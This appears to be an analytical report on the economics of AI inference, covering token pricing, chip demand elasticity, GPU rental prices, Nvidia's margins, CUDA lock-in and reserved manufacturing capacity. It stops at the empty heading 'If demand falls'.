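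### Will frontier models become infrastructure?

Evans argued in July 2026 that high frontier prices are unlikely to last. Demand exceeded supply, mainly because software developers had suddenly found AI very useful, and a trillion dollars or more of new data centres was on the way. He expected prices to come under pressure once the shortage eased, and most of the profit to go to companies that build products with the models.

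Evans prefers to compare AI to mobile data. Traffic grew by several orders of magnitude over 20 years, and mobile operators now have revenue of about a trillion dollars a year. But their share prices have stayed roughly flat, because other companies captured the value of what people did with the data. He thinks this is a better comparison than the fibre-optic networks of the 1990s. Most of the cost of fibre was the one-time expense of digging trenches, while mobile operators and AI companies have to buy more equipment as usage grows.

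Evans does not claim to know the outcome, and he says that analogies cannot predict it. He argues that frontier developers can keep their pricing power only if something changes. Their models might come to excel at different things, or become more useful as more people use them. A model might replace the software around it, letting its developer charge for finished work. Governments might restrict open-weight models. Evans saw no sign that competition was weakening, since both Meta and xAI had returned to the leaderboards within the previous six months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lends him some support, finding that the gap between the top models is shrinking and that competition is moving towards cost and reliability.

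Models with similar test scores may still suit different customers, and the evidence from OpenRouter supports this for business use. Caoui (2025) analysed consumers' choices between pairs of answers from different models and found that their tastes differed mainly over style, such as tone, length and formatting. Style is probably a weak basis for a lasting premium, because a rival can train its model to write differently. An advantage in difficult work is harder to copy. On Vercel's gateway, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of coding tokens in July, but Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the money.

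Separating old capabilities from new ones makes these positions easier to reconcile. The price of any capability falls very quickly once several developers can offer it. Du gives an example from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 cost $15 per million input tokens in late 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 appeared a few months later at 55 cents. OpenAI's next large reasoning model, o3, sold for $10. Competition had removed much of the premium for o1's capabilities, but OpenAI could still charge a high price for a better model.

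A frontier developer's pricing power therefore depends on releasing new models that do valuable work cheaper models can't. In July, Anthropic's price premium on Vercel's gateway grew from 3.4 to 4.4 times, which suggests that the capability gap still mattered to customers. The success of Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 in the same month suggests that open-weight developers were closing that gap in some kinds of work. Evans's longer-term prediction had not come true by the summer of 2026, but a few months of evidence from a period of scarce computing can't refute it.

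### What a commodity market would need

Traders can buy corn or electricity without inspecting it because they agree on how to measure it and what quality to expect. *The Graded Kilobyte* (Sarantinos, 2026) proposes a similar market for inference. Sarantinos works for Veltisto, which is developing a commercial version of the idea, so he has an interest in its success. The proposal is still useful for showing how much such a market lacks.

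Buyers and sellers would first need a common unit. Tokens are a poor one because different models divide the same text differently, and customers cannot always count them independently. Sarantinos proposes charging per kilobyte of output after compressing it with zstd, a free program. Repetitive text compresses well, so a seller would earn little by padding its answers. Input and hidden reasoning would be free, so a seller that reasoned with fewer tokens would keep the savings.

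One objection to billing only for output is that a 100,000-token prompt with a one-word answer would cost a lot to process and bring in almost nothing. Sarantinos expects sellers to cover this cost by raising the price of output for everyone. Customers with short prompts would then subsidise those with long ones, and some might look for a seller that bills for input.

Quality is harder to measure than quantity. Customers often cannot tell whether an answer is correct even after reading it, so Sarantinos wants independent graders to test the models. The graders would write new questions for each test so that developers could not train on the answers. They would also slip questions with known answers into about 0.05% of ordinary traffic to catch sellers that substituted a cheaper version of their model. The best publicly available model would define Grade-100, and others would get lower grades,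 such as Grade-97 or Grade-85. A customer could then order Grade-97 output from any seller.

With a unit and a grade, a grader could publish an index of current prices, and companies could use it to fix future prices through forward contracts. Suppose a customer agrees to pay $2 per thousand graded kilobytes for six months. If the index falls to $1.50, the customer buys at that price and pays the other party the 50-cent difference. If it rises to $2.50, the other party pays the customer 50 cents. The customer's net cost is $2 either way, and if the other party sells inference, its income is predictable too. Sarantinos expects dealers to offer such contracts first, followed by regular auctions, speculators and eventually an exchange.

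Marketplaces such as OpenRouter already let customers compare sellers, but token prices do not come with an agreed grade. A single grade might also not reflect what different customers want. If one model is best at programming and another at translation, a programmer and a translator will disagree about which deserves the higher grade. If models became more alike, grades would be easier to agree on, but Sarantinos notes that grading would also cost more because similar models take more testing to tell apart. He also concedes that the scheme assumes models will keep differing in strengths and prices, since otherwise grading them would have little value.

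## What cheaper tokens do to chip demand and to Nvidia's margin

Nvidia's gross profit is the number of chips it sells multiplied by its profit on each one. A software improvement that halves the chips needed per token would halve Nvidia's chip sales if customers bought the same number of tokens. Because the improvement also makes tokens cheaper, customers buy more of them, and the effect on chip sales depends on how many more.

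### Elasticity and the rebound effect

The elasticity in the previous section was for one host's sales. Some of the customers it gained by cutting its price came from other hosts. A customer who moves between hosts still needs about the same number of chips. Chip demand therefore depends on the elasticity of the whole market, which is usually lower than that of a single seller.

Suppose software doubles the tokens each chip produces and the price of a token halves. With a constant elasticity e, customers buy 2^e times as many tokens. Each token needs half as many chips, so:

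new chip demand ÷ old chip demand = 2^e ÷ 2 = 2^(e − 1)

| Elasticity | Tokens bought | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | down 50% |
| 0.7 | up 62% | down 19% |
| 1 | up 100% | no change |
| 1.5 | up 183% | up 41% |

Economists call the lost part of the saving the rebound effect. At an elasticity of 0.7, extra use cancels a little over 60% of the saving in chips. Above 1, extra use outweighs the saving, so total chip use rises. This is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

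The formula assumes that token sellers pass on the whole saving. If they pass on only half, the price falls by 25%. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy about 54% more tokens, and chip demand falls by 23% instead of rising by 41%. Sellers pass on more of their savings when they compete harder, so a commodity market in models would help Nvidia's sales volume.

The larger the improvement, the more its effect on chip demand depends on elasticity. SemiAnalysis measured about 1,000 tokens a second from a B300 running DeepSeek R1 without three software optimisations, and about 14,000 with all of them. A 14-fold improvement would multiply chip demand by 3.7 if elasticity were 1.5, but cut it by 55% if elasticity were 0.7. Large operators already use much of this software, so they would not get the whole gain at once.

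### How large the rebound has been

Nobody has a good estimate of the market's elasticity. *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026), by the venture capital firm Wing VC, argues that it is above 1. While prices were falling, OpenAI's revenue grew from $3.7 billion in 2024 to a reported annual rate of more than $40 billion by August 2026. The analysis acknowledges that the revenue, orders and token counts it combines show a direction but do not measure an elasticity.

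A bigger problem with this evidence is that the models also improved. A better product sells more at any price, so some of this growth would have happened even if tokens had not become cheaper.

The same problem affects newer figures from Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive. According to Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), which includes a translation of Nvidia's November earnings call, she said that token prices had fallen almost 60% since May and that weekly token volume on OpenRouter had grown 3.5-fold in three months. Dividing the log change in volume by the log change in price gives an elasticity of about 1.4. But the two changes cover different periods, OpenRouter may have taken customers from other channels, and some of the fall in the average price probably came from customers moving to cheaper models, as happened on Vercel's gateway.

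Usage data do show how a rebound could work. Wing VC cites a study of OpenRouter in which the median prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens in late 2023 to more than 6,000 in late 2025. Kress put agents' share of all tokens at about 80%. When tokens are cheap, a programmer can let an agent reread a whole codebase and try several fixes, which would have been hard to justify at 2023 prices.

The rebound has limits, though. A company that already processes every invoice with AI has no more invoices to process, and a programmer who must check an agent's work has limited time to do it. Electricity is another limit. The price of reserving generating capacity on PJM, the grid that serves the largest cluster of American data centres, rose from $28.92 to $333.44 per megawatt-day in four auctions. An operator that can't get more power can't install more chips, even if its customers want more tokens.

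Chip demand could fall for a while even if the long-run elasticity is well above 1. Better software can raise the output of every installed chip within days, but customers may need months to find new uses for the extra tokens.

Rising volume also doesn't guarantee profit. Wing VC notes that the price of internet bandwidth fell from about $1,200 per megabit per second to less than $1. Traffic doubled every year, even through the telecom bust, yet the companies that owned the networks kept almost none of the gains.

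### Who keeps the profit

Suppose one accelerator produces tokens over its working life that customers would pay up to $200 for. The chip costs $30 to make, and power, buildings and staff cost another $40. That leaves $130 for somebody to keep.

| Token sellers | Chip sellers | Price of the chip | Who keeps the $130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many, with identical models | One | $160 | The chip seller |
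| One | Many, with identical chips | $30 | The token seller |
| Many, with identical models | Many, with identical chips | $30 | Customers, who pay $70 for the tokens |

The first case shows how competition among token sellers can benefit a supplier. A token seller that paid $120 for the chip would make $40, so a competitor would be willing to pay $130, and the bidding would continue until the price reached $160. At that price, the token sellers would make no profit and the chip seller would receive the full $160.

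The last case assumes that manufacturers can produce as many chips as buyers want. In a shortage, buyers bid up the price of even identical chips, and the profit goes to whoever controls the scarce part.

Actual margins are consistent with profit going to whatever is scarce. TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix both sell products that are in short supply, and Wing VC reports a gross margin of 67.7% at TSMC and an operating margin of 76% at SK Hynix. Cursor, which resold other companies' models, reportedly had a gross margin of minus 23% in the quarter that ended in January 2026. But a token seller with something scarce of its own can earn a high margin despite an upstream bottleneck. Anthropic also depends on other companies' chips, yet SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic's margin on inference rose from 38% to about 70% in a year, well above Evans's 40 to 50% for inference generally.

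Nvidia's margin would fall if buyers had a good enough substitute and could switch to it cheaply. Software that doubles the output of every company's chips does not make rival chips better substitutes. If software raises the output of only Nvidia's chips, Nvidia can charge more for them, even though tokens have become cheaper.

The margin would also fall if supply exceeded demand and Nvidia had to cut prices to sell what it had ordered from its suppliers. A slowdown in demand alone need not lower it. At a 75% margin, the price of a chip is four times its direct cost. By the pricing formula in the previous section, a profit-maximising seller would choose that price if the elasticity of demand for its own chips were about 1.33. If demand doubled or halved at every price, gross profit would double or halve with it, but the elasticity and the margin would stay the same.

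### Do thin margins make buyers push harder?

An opposing argument is that thin margins on tokens would eventually hurt Nvidia. Suppose a host of open-weight models spends $95 to produce $100 worth of tokens, and 60% of that cost, or $57, goes on chips. A 10% cut in chip prices would raise its profit from $5 to $10.70. A developer with a 50% margin spends $30 on chips for the same revenue, so the same cut would raise its profit only from $50 to $53, giving it less reason to seek cheaper chips.

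The host has far more reason to look for cheaper chips. But if every host gets the same discount, they soon have to pass it on to customers to stay competitive. A host gains for longer only if it saves money in a way its competitors don't, such as by switching to a rival chip before they do. Switching takes engineers and time, and a host that makes $5 on every $100 may not be able to pay for it.

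Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which have all designed their own accelerators, have more money to spend than a small host struggling to break even. Commodity inference would give token sellers more reason to want cheaper chips, but it would also leave them less money to spend on getting them. I expect the pressure for cheaper chips would work best once richer companies have made a rival chip easy to use, so that small hosts can switch at little cost.

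### The DeepSeek episode

In January 2025, after DeepSeek released its inexpensive reasoning model R1, many investors concluded that if good models needed so little computing, the world would need fewer Nvidia chips. Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value in one day. Microsoft's Nadella took the opposite view the same day, writing "Jevons paradox strikes again", a reference to the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase total demand for it.

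Nadella's prediction has held up better. Nvidia (2025) reported that its quarterly revenue rose from $35.1 billion in autumn 2024 to $57.0 billion a year later. Quarterly revenue then doubled by autumn 2026. According to Wing VC, in October 2025 Nvidia expected $500 billion of orders for its Blackwell and Rubin chips, and five months later it expected at least $1 trillion through 2027.

The episode shows that a large gain in efficiency does not have to reduce chip sales. It is weaker evidence for the Jevons paradox, because nobody knows how many chips Nvidia would have sold without DeepSeek's improvements. Reasoning models and agents were arriving at the same time, and both use many more tokens per task. The episode also did not test whether Nvidia could keep its margin against a good substitute, since R1 was a cheaper model, not a cheaper chip.

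### What it costs to rent a chip

Chip rental prices show market changes sooner than Nvidia's accounts do because cloud companies can adjust them from week to week. The H100, the main chip of the Hopper generation, was scarce in 2023 and rented for several dollars an hour. Rents then fell as supply caught up. According to Parameter, an H100 rented for $1.70 an hour in October 2025, and the price rose about 40% to $2.35 by spring 2026.

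This was unusual, since computer equipment normally loses value as better models appear. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, SemiAnalysis, which has kept rental indices since 2023, compared looking for a cluster of chips to buying drugs. 24/7 Wall St.'s *What Nvidia’s CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand* (2026) reported that, by Kress's figures from May, rents had risen 20% that year for the H100 and 15% for the still older A100.

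| Date in 2026 | Chip | Dollars per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | H200 | 7, then about 4 | Spot index, three weeks apart |
| Mid-October | H100 | 2.74 | Neocloud transactions |
| Mid-October | H100 | 3.53 | Median advertised price |
| 28 November | B200 | 9.52 | Implied rental price |
| 28 November | B300 | 10.85 | Implied rental price |

These prices are not strictly comparable. The two October figures, both from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), differ by almost 30% for the same chip. Spot prices, for chips rented at short notice, also swing more than contract prices. BeInCrypto's *Nvidia's Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper* presented the fall in the H200's price in May as a challenge to the idea that chips were scarce, but rents for Hopper chips were higher again by autumn.

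In November, Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reported that the H100's rent had risen nearly 60% over the past year, which agrees with the increase from $1.70 to $2.74. On the earnings call, Kress said some customers had renewed multi-year Hopper contracts at up to twice the original price and that the B300's rent had risen more than 60% since its launch.

Chips can become more expensive to rent while tokens become cheaper if each chip produces enough additional tokens. An operator's hourly revenue from a chip is the number of tokens it produces in that hour multiplied by the price per token. If the price falls 60%, the chip must produce 2.5 times as many tokens to earn the same amount. Better software can supply some of that increase, and a shift towards smaller models probably supplies some too.

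A shortage of new chips also helps explain why operators still pay $2.74 an hour for an H100. SemiAnalysis found that each chip in the best GB300 configuration produced about 17 times as many tokens as an H100 in its best configuration. If operators could get all the new chips they wanted, few would pay that much for an H100 unless their own work gained much less than 17-fold from switching.

The shortage showed signs of easing by the end of November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" that had appeared in the preceding weeks. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that in the week to 28 November, rental prices rose for the B200, H100 and H200 and fell for the B300.

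High rents may not be a good sign for Nvidia. Its shares had fallen by almost half since October, and Sing Tao Daily mentions an analysis that linked the rise in H100 rents to tighter credit. A company that can't borrow to buy chips may have to rent them, which would raise rents while reducing Nvidia's sales. It is too early to say whether the overhang will last. If it does, neoclouds will probably lose income first, and Nvidia will later receive smaller orders or charge lower prices.

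### Nvidia's results and the lower forecast

In its latest results, announced on 17 November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, $107.6 billion of it from data centres. Three years earlier, according to Morningstar, the company had revenue of $18.1 billion and an adjusted gross margin of 75%.

| Quarter ending in October | Revenue, billion dollars | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
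| 2023 | 18.1 | 75% (adjusted) |
| 2024 | 35.1 | 74.6% |
| 2025 | 57.0 | 73.4% |
| 2026 | 115.8 | 74.8% |

Nvidia's revenue grew more than sixfold while the price of a given level of AI ability fell by a factor of hundreds, and its margin hardly moved. This is strong evidence that cheap tokens alone do not reduce Nvidia's margin. It is also a little surprising that the margin did not rise much when B300 rents rose by more than 60%, since Nvidia could presumably have charged more for the chips. Cloud companies that already had them seem to have kept much of the gain. Kress said that Nvidia charges all customers the same prices and allocates scarce chips according to whether customers' data centres and financing are ready.

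The forecast for the following quarter is less favourable. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion and a gross margin of 71 to 72% in that quarter, which has 14 weeks instead of 13. At the middle of the forecast, gross profit would rise from $86.6 billion to about $93 billion. Weekly revenue would rise, but weekly gross profit would stay almost exactly the same, at about $6.6 billion.

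A fall in the margin from 74.8% to 71.5% could come from a 13% rise in the cost of each chip or a 12% cut in its price. Nvidia gave no reason in the outlook, but the evidence points mainly to costs. A year earlier, Kress had warned of rising input costs and said that Nvidia was working to hold its margin in the mid-seventies (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs led the company to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027.

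Kress called the coming quarter the low point for Nvidia's margin and expected 72 to 73% in fiscal 2028. That is still below the recent level, so Nvidia doesn't seem to expect higher prices to recover all of the extra cost. She expressed confidence in Nvidia's pricing but did not rule out changing it in response to competition. The company also raised its forecast of revenue growth for fiscal 2028 from 70% to about 75% (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Nvidia would be unlikely to raise that forecast if it were cutting prices because it couldn't sell its chips.

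If costs are the main reason, the profit Nvidia loses goes to its suppliers, most likely the makers of memory, the most expensive component. Token sellers get none of it. The suppliers would be profiting from a bottleneck at Nvidia's expense, as Nvidia does at its customers' expense. Samsung's finance chief has warned that memory supply will tighten further in 2027.

### Electrons to tokens

Huang gave the best-known argument that Nvidia can avoid becoming a commodity supplier in an April interview with Dwarkesh Patel, seven months before he resigned as chief executive. Patel asked whether Nvidia was a software company, since others manufacture its chips, and whether cheap AI-written software would therefore commoditise it. Huang replied that "something has to transform electrons to tokens" and that this would be hard to commoditise completely. He described Nvidia's job as supplying everything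 between the electricity and the token that its partners cannot.

He argued that some tokens are worth more than others, and that making them more valuable takes a lot of engineering and invention that people are far from fully understanding. Competitors can't simply copy a finished design as long as the methods keep changing.

The difficulty of making tokens is a good reason to expect few competitors, but a product can be very hard to make and still be a commodity. The three makers of memory chips, for example, are earning extraordinary margins, yet Wing VC expects those margins to fall eventually, as they have after earlier shortages, because the suppliers keep adding capacity and their products are close substitutes. Nvidia's chips could also become a commodity if buyers come to see other chips that produce tokens, such as Google's TPUs, as close substitutes.

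Huang's argument also leaves open who gets the extra value when tokens become more valuable. When Anthropic trains a better model, the same chip produces more valuable tokens. Nvidia may be able to collect part of that value by charging more for the chip when chips are scarce, but Anthropic could keep most of it when they are plentiful.

In the same interview, Huang said that no bottleneck in the chip supply chain lasts longer than two or three years, because manufacturers expand once they see the demand. If he is right, scarcity can't protect Nvidia's margin for long, and the company will need customers to prefer its chips even when others are easy to buy.

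## Why buyers stay with Nvidia: software and reserved manufacturing capacity

Nvidia's customers have two main reasons to keep buying its chips when a rival offers cheaper ones. Their software may already run on Nvidia's chips, and moving it to other chips would take time and engineers. The rival may also be unable to supply enough chips, because Nvidia has reserved much of the manufacturing capacity. AI is making the software easier to replace, but manufacturing capacity has become harder to get.

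### CUDA, kernels and frameworks

Most of the work in running a language model is matrix multiplication. An accelerator does each step by running a kernel, a small program that many parts of the chip carry out at once. A kernel for matrix multiplication copies a block of each matrix from main memory into a small, fast memory inside the processor, multiplies the blocks, stores the result and repeats the process with the next blocks. The best block size depends on how much fast memory the chip has and on the dimensions of its multiplication units, so a kernel tuned for one chip may run slowly on another or fail to run at all.

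CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing kernels. It includes a programming language based on C++, a compiler, and libraries of prewritten kernels such as cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and NCCL for moving data between chips. Many developers never write CUDA code themselves. They describe a model in PyTorch, a framework that picks a kernel for each step, and run the finished model with a serving program such as vLLM, which batches users' requests and manages memory. Engineers who need a new kernel can write it in Triton, a language from OpenAI whose compiler handles many of the chip-specific details.

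PyTorch, Triton and vLLM also work with some other companies' chips, but don't necessarily run as well on them. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia contributes a great deal to the part of Triton that produces code for the chip. A framework can run best on the chips of the company that has worked hardest on it. This may partly explain why AMD's chips did so badly against Nvidia's in the InferenceX tests with a shared open-source program, and so much better with AMD's own software.

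### What it takes to move a model

An engineer who moves a model to another company's chips has to get the serving program running there and replace any missing kernels. The engineer may also have to divide the model's work among the chips in a new way, because companies connect their chips differently. Nvidia connects up to 72 chips through switches. Google can link about 8,000 TPUs at high speed without a switch, but data may have to pass through other chips on the way, as Dylan Patel explained to Sequoia. If the new chip lacks a number format that the old one used, the engineer must convert the model and check that its answers are still good. The work continues after the move because most of the open-source libraries involved change about twice a week.

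Whether moving a model to new chips is worthwhile depends mainly on how much the company spends on chips. Suppose the move costs $5 million in engineers' time, and the new chips are 20% cheaper to use.

| | Small company | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on chips | $2 million | $10 billion |
| Yearly saving | $400,000 | $2 billion |
| Time to recover $5 million | 12.5 years | about a day |

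A frontier developer has more complicated software, but even if moving it cost 100 times as much, the developer would recover the money in three months. The small company would do better to stay with Nvidia, or to stop running models and buy tokens from a host.

Frontier developers have also written much of their own software. Dylan Patel said that OpenAI split off its own version of PyTorch long ago and that Anthropic does not rely heavily on the open-source versions of such programs either. According to Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI has replaced Nvidia's cuBLAS and NCCL libraries with its own software, which can also produce code for other accelerators.

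### Huang's case for the installed base

Huang based his case on the wide use and reliability of Nvidia's products rather than the difficulty of writing kernels. He argued that developers want their software to run on as many computers as possible, and that several hundred million Nvidia chips are already in use. Every major cloud offers them, so a young company can choose Nvidia before it knows which cloud it will use. Its engineers can also trust Nvidia's software enough to assume that, when something breaks, the fault is probably in their own code.

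Huang cited the engineers Nvidia assigns to AI developers as a reason for the largest customers to stay. He said these engineers often make a developer's model or kernel run 1.5 to 3 times as fast, but he gave no measurements to support the claim. A developer that left Nvidia would lose this help, though another chip supplier could offer its own. Huang also cited the absence of TPUs from SemiAnalysis's benchmark as a sign that they could not compete on cost. TPUs joined the benchmark five months later and beat Blackwell in one of the comparisons described earlier.

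Dwarkesh Patel doubted that the installed base matters to the customers who provide most of Nvidia's revenue. Five hyperscalers accounted for about 60% of it, and they can write their own kernels. Huang replied that most of the chips they buy are for outside customers, who want Nvidia because the rest of their software already works on it. Patel answered that much of that outside demand comes from a few large developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which can also write their own software. Huang disagreed, saying that there are tens of thousands of AI companies.

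Newer sales figures seem at first to support Huang. In August, Estrada (2026) reported in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from* that roughly half of Nvidia's data-centre business came from customers other than hyperscalers. In the quarter that ended in October, those customers bought $47.5 billion of the $107.6 billion total, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Their purchases had grown 195% in a year, while the hyperscalers' had grown about 70%.

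But this group includes neoclouds, which rent many of their chips to the same few frontier developers. A sale to CoreWeave counts as business outside the hyperscalers even if OpenAI uses the chips. Settling the argument would require knowing who runs models on the chips and who wrote the software, and sales by type of buyer don't show either.

### Kernels written by AI

If AI can write good kernels, smaller companies can afford to move too. In the example above, cutting the cost of the move from $5 million to $500,000 would let the small company recover it in 15 months instead of 12.5 years.

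AI is unusually well suited to writing kernels because they are easy to check. A computer can run a new kernel, compare its output with that of one known to be correct, and time it. An AI model can therefore try many versions and keep the fastest correct one, and its developer can use the same test to train the model. Dwarkesh Patel raised this point with Jensen Huang, and Dylan Patel thinks AI's ability to write kernels has already removed at least part of Nvidia's software advantage. Sonya Huang, one of Dylan Patel's interviewers at Sequoia, added that only about ten companies train important models and that they seem willing to write kernels for four or five kinds of chip if necessary.

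Huang answered that Nvidia also uses a lot of AI to write its kernels. AI would then speed up everyone's software, and Nvidia might keep its lead. But a chip's hardware limits how fast any kernel can run. As AI brings every company's software closer to that limit, differences in software should shrink and the hardware should matter more.

Some uses still run far below the limit. In the earlier GLM-5 example, even the best software gave a single user only about a ninth of the chips' theoretical speed. Nvidia's engineers and their rivals both have plenty of room to improve on that. A fast kernel is only one part of a service that must coordinate many chips and run for months without failing. Tests of single kernels would not show how well AI can handle the other parts.

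### Models shaped for Nvidia's chips

Dylan Patel attributes Nvidia's hold on smaller customers to the co-design described earlier, and argues that what people call the CUDA moat has little to do with CUDA. Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others design their open-weight models for Nvidia's chips, so companies that host or adapt those models would still need the chips even if AI could write all their kernels.

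The dimensions of a model's matrices are one reason. Suppose a chip's multiplication unit handles 256 columns at a time, and a matrix has 640. The chip needs three passes, enough for 768 columns, and wastes a sixth of that capacity. A chip that handles 128 columns at a time needs exactly five passes and wastes nothing. A better kernel can reduce some losses of this kind, but eliminating them may require a different model.

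The effect varies by model. Qwen3.5, for example, was cheaper to run on Google's TPU than on Blackwell in the eight-bit comparison. The effect could also stop favouring Nvidia. According to Dylan Patel, DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for both Blackwell and a chip from the Chinese technology company Huawei. He also thinks that if Google released very good open-weight models, their users would start looking for TPUs.

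Huang disagreed with Dwarkesh Patel about much else, but he described the same mechanism. He said it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if a new DeepSeek model appeared first on Huawei's chips, because models that run best on other hardware would put Nvidia at a disadvantage. This makes Dylan Patel's explanation more credible, although Huang was arguing for permission to sell chips in China and so had a reason to stress the danger.

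For a frontier developer, this kind of tie mostly lasts as long as a model does. Google designs each Gemini model for a particular generation of TPU, and Dylan Patel says these models run much less well on older TPUs. A developer has to redo part of this work for every new generation anyway, so changing suppliers is relatively easy when it starts a new model. A host doesn't get this opportunity, because it has to take the models that other companies release.

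### The purchase of Hugging Face

Open-weight models mostly reach their users through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion, about two weeks of Nvidia's current gross profit. Huang (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that more than 18 million people use the platform to share over 3 million models, and more than 200,000 companies use it to find, test, adapt and run AI.

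Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model developer, cloud and type of accelerator, and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia keeps this promise, a user will still be able to download a model and run it on a TPU.

Nvidia could still gain smaller advantages without breaking the promise. It could make sure that every popular model works well on its own chips on the day of release, before anyone has done the same for other chips. It could make its own cloud partners the default choice, or give more prominence to versions of a model in the four-bit format that Blackwell supports and the TPU7x does not. It could also use download data to see early which models its engineers should work on. These steps would strengthen the tie that Dylan Patel describes, without forcing anyone to buy an Nvidia chip.

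Nvidia already had some of this influence, having released more than 500 models on Hugging Face. Huang called the company the largest contributor of open models and data there. The purchase also gives Nvidia a reason for restraint. Anyone may copy an open-weight model to another website, so developers could leave if they came to see Hugging Face as a way to promote Nvidia's products, and Nvidia would have bought a platform with fewer users. The deal is therefore more likely to affect which chip works best without extra effort than which chips people can use.

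### Wafers, packaging and memory

However good its software, a rival also has to get its chips made. An accelerator needs three things that few companies can supply.

TSMC makes the processors on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many chips. Its most advanced manufacturing processes are N3 and N2. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked and connected vertically. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory stacks on a base with very dense wiring. TSMC calls its version CoWoS.

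A company can build only as many accelerators as its scarcest input allows. If it can get processors for 100,000 accelerators, packaging for 120,000 and memory for 70,000, it can build 70,000. A rival with an excellent design but no memory can't build any. Replacing the stacked memory with ordinary memory would make the chip much slower at generating text. Some companies, such as Cerebras, keep the model in memory on the processor itself, but Dylan Patel says this makes very large models with long prompts difficult to run.

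Packaging was the main bottleneck for about two years, until TSMC expanded its packaging capacity several times over. Memory is now in shortest supply, and CIO Dive reports that Nvidia expects the shortage to last through fiscal 2028, which ends in early 2028.

Wafers may be the next bottleneck. Dwarkesh Patel cited SemiAnalysis estimates that AI chips would use 60% of TSMC's N3 capacity in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Nvidia is the largest customer for N3 and one of the largest for N2, but its share of N3 must be below 60% in 2026 because that figure includes AI chips from Google, Amazon and others. The rise from 60% to 86% would give AI chips 43% more wafers even without a new factory, at the expense of phones and other products. After 2027 there will be little capacity left to take from those products, so further growth will depend on new factories and on N2.

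Huang thinks no bottleneck lasts more than two or three years, which would apply here too. But Patel replied that other guests had told him the opposite and that he did not know enough about the technology to judge.

### What Nvidia has reserved

Nvidia has responded to the shortages by committing to purchases far in advance. In April 2026, Dwarkesh Patel put these commitments at almost $100 billion. By August, GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* reported $279 billion for supply and capacity. By November, secwatch.observer reported $390 billion, a 40% increase in one quarter and twice the rate of revenue growth. Kerravala reports that the supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

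Most of the recent growth seems to come from memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* cites SemiAnalysis for this. Nvidia normally publishes its full quarterly report, which should give more detail, on the same day as its results, but *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026) says this report would follow in "the coming weeks".

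Huang said that some of Nvidia's influence over suppliers does not appear in these figures. He spends much of his time telling the heads of supply companies how large he expects the market to become, and they build factories partly because they trust Nvidia to buy the output and find customers for it. A small chip designer could make the same forecast, but a supplier would take a much bigger risk by building a factory for that company. By his account, Nvidia has no legal contract with TSMC. The two companies have worked together for almost 30 years and rely on what he called "rough justice".

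### Securing supply and raising rivals' costs

A company can reserve capacity because it needs it, because it wants to keep it from others, or both. Suppose memory makers can supply 100 units, Nvidia needs 60 and its rivals need 50. If Nvidia reserves only the 60 it needs, its rivals must compete for the remaining 40 and pay a higher price. If it reserves 80, its rivals are left with 20, but Nvidia has paid for 20 units it can't use.

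Tom's Hardware is more critical, arguing that Nvidia's purchases effectively deny rivals enough manufacturing capacity at TSMC and elsewhere, and that this contributes to Nvidia's dominance, along with its chips and software.

The evidence from 2026 fits the 60-unit case better, because Nvidia itself was short of supply. SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026) reports that Kress described the August forecast of 70% growth in fiscal 2028 as limited by supply, while customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling. If she meant that revenue could double, supply would cover about 85% of demand. Chen's *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%* (2026) puts the share lower. Both figures may overstate the shortage, because customers who fear one often ask for more than they need. Still, a company that can sell everything it makes has little reason to buy memory and leave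 it unused.

Nvidia's purchases can hurt rivals even if Nvidia doesn't intend them to. A rival that needs memory in 2027 has to buy from what Nvidia and other early buyers have left. Rivals can still get a lot, though. Dylan Patel expected Google to be making more than ten million TPUs within about two years, compared with several tens of millions of Nvidia chips. Google can afford to reserve capacity for itself, so the shortage probably does more harm to new chip companies that can't afford to.

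Over a longer period, advance purchases may even help rivals. If a memory maker builds a factory only because Nvidia has promised to buy from it, total supply grows, and others can buy the part that Nvidia has not reserved. A two-year agreement would leave the factory open to all buyers afterwards, but one that lasts until 2030 could keep much of the new capacity out of rivals' reach even after the general shortage has ended.

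Nvidia has forecast lower margins because its costs are rising, even though it has reserved supply. Its supply agreements therefore seem to guarantee quantity better than price.

### If demand falls

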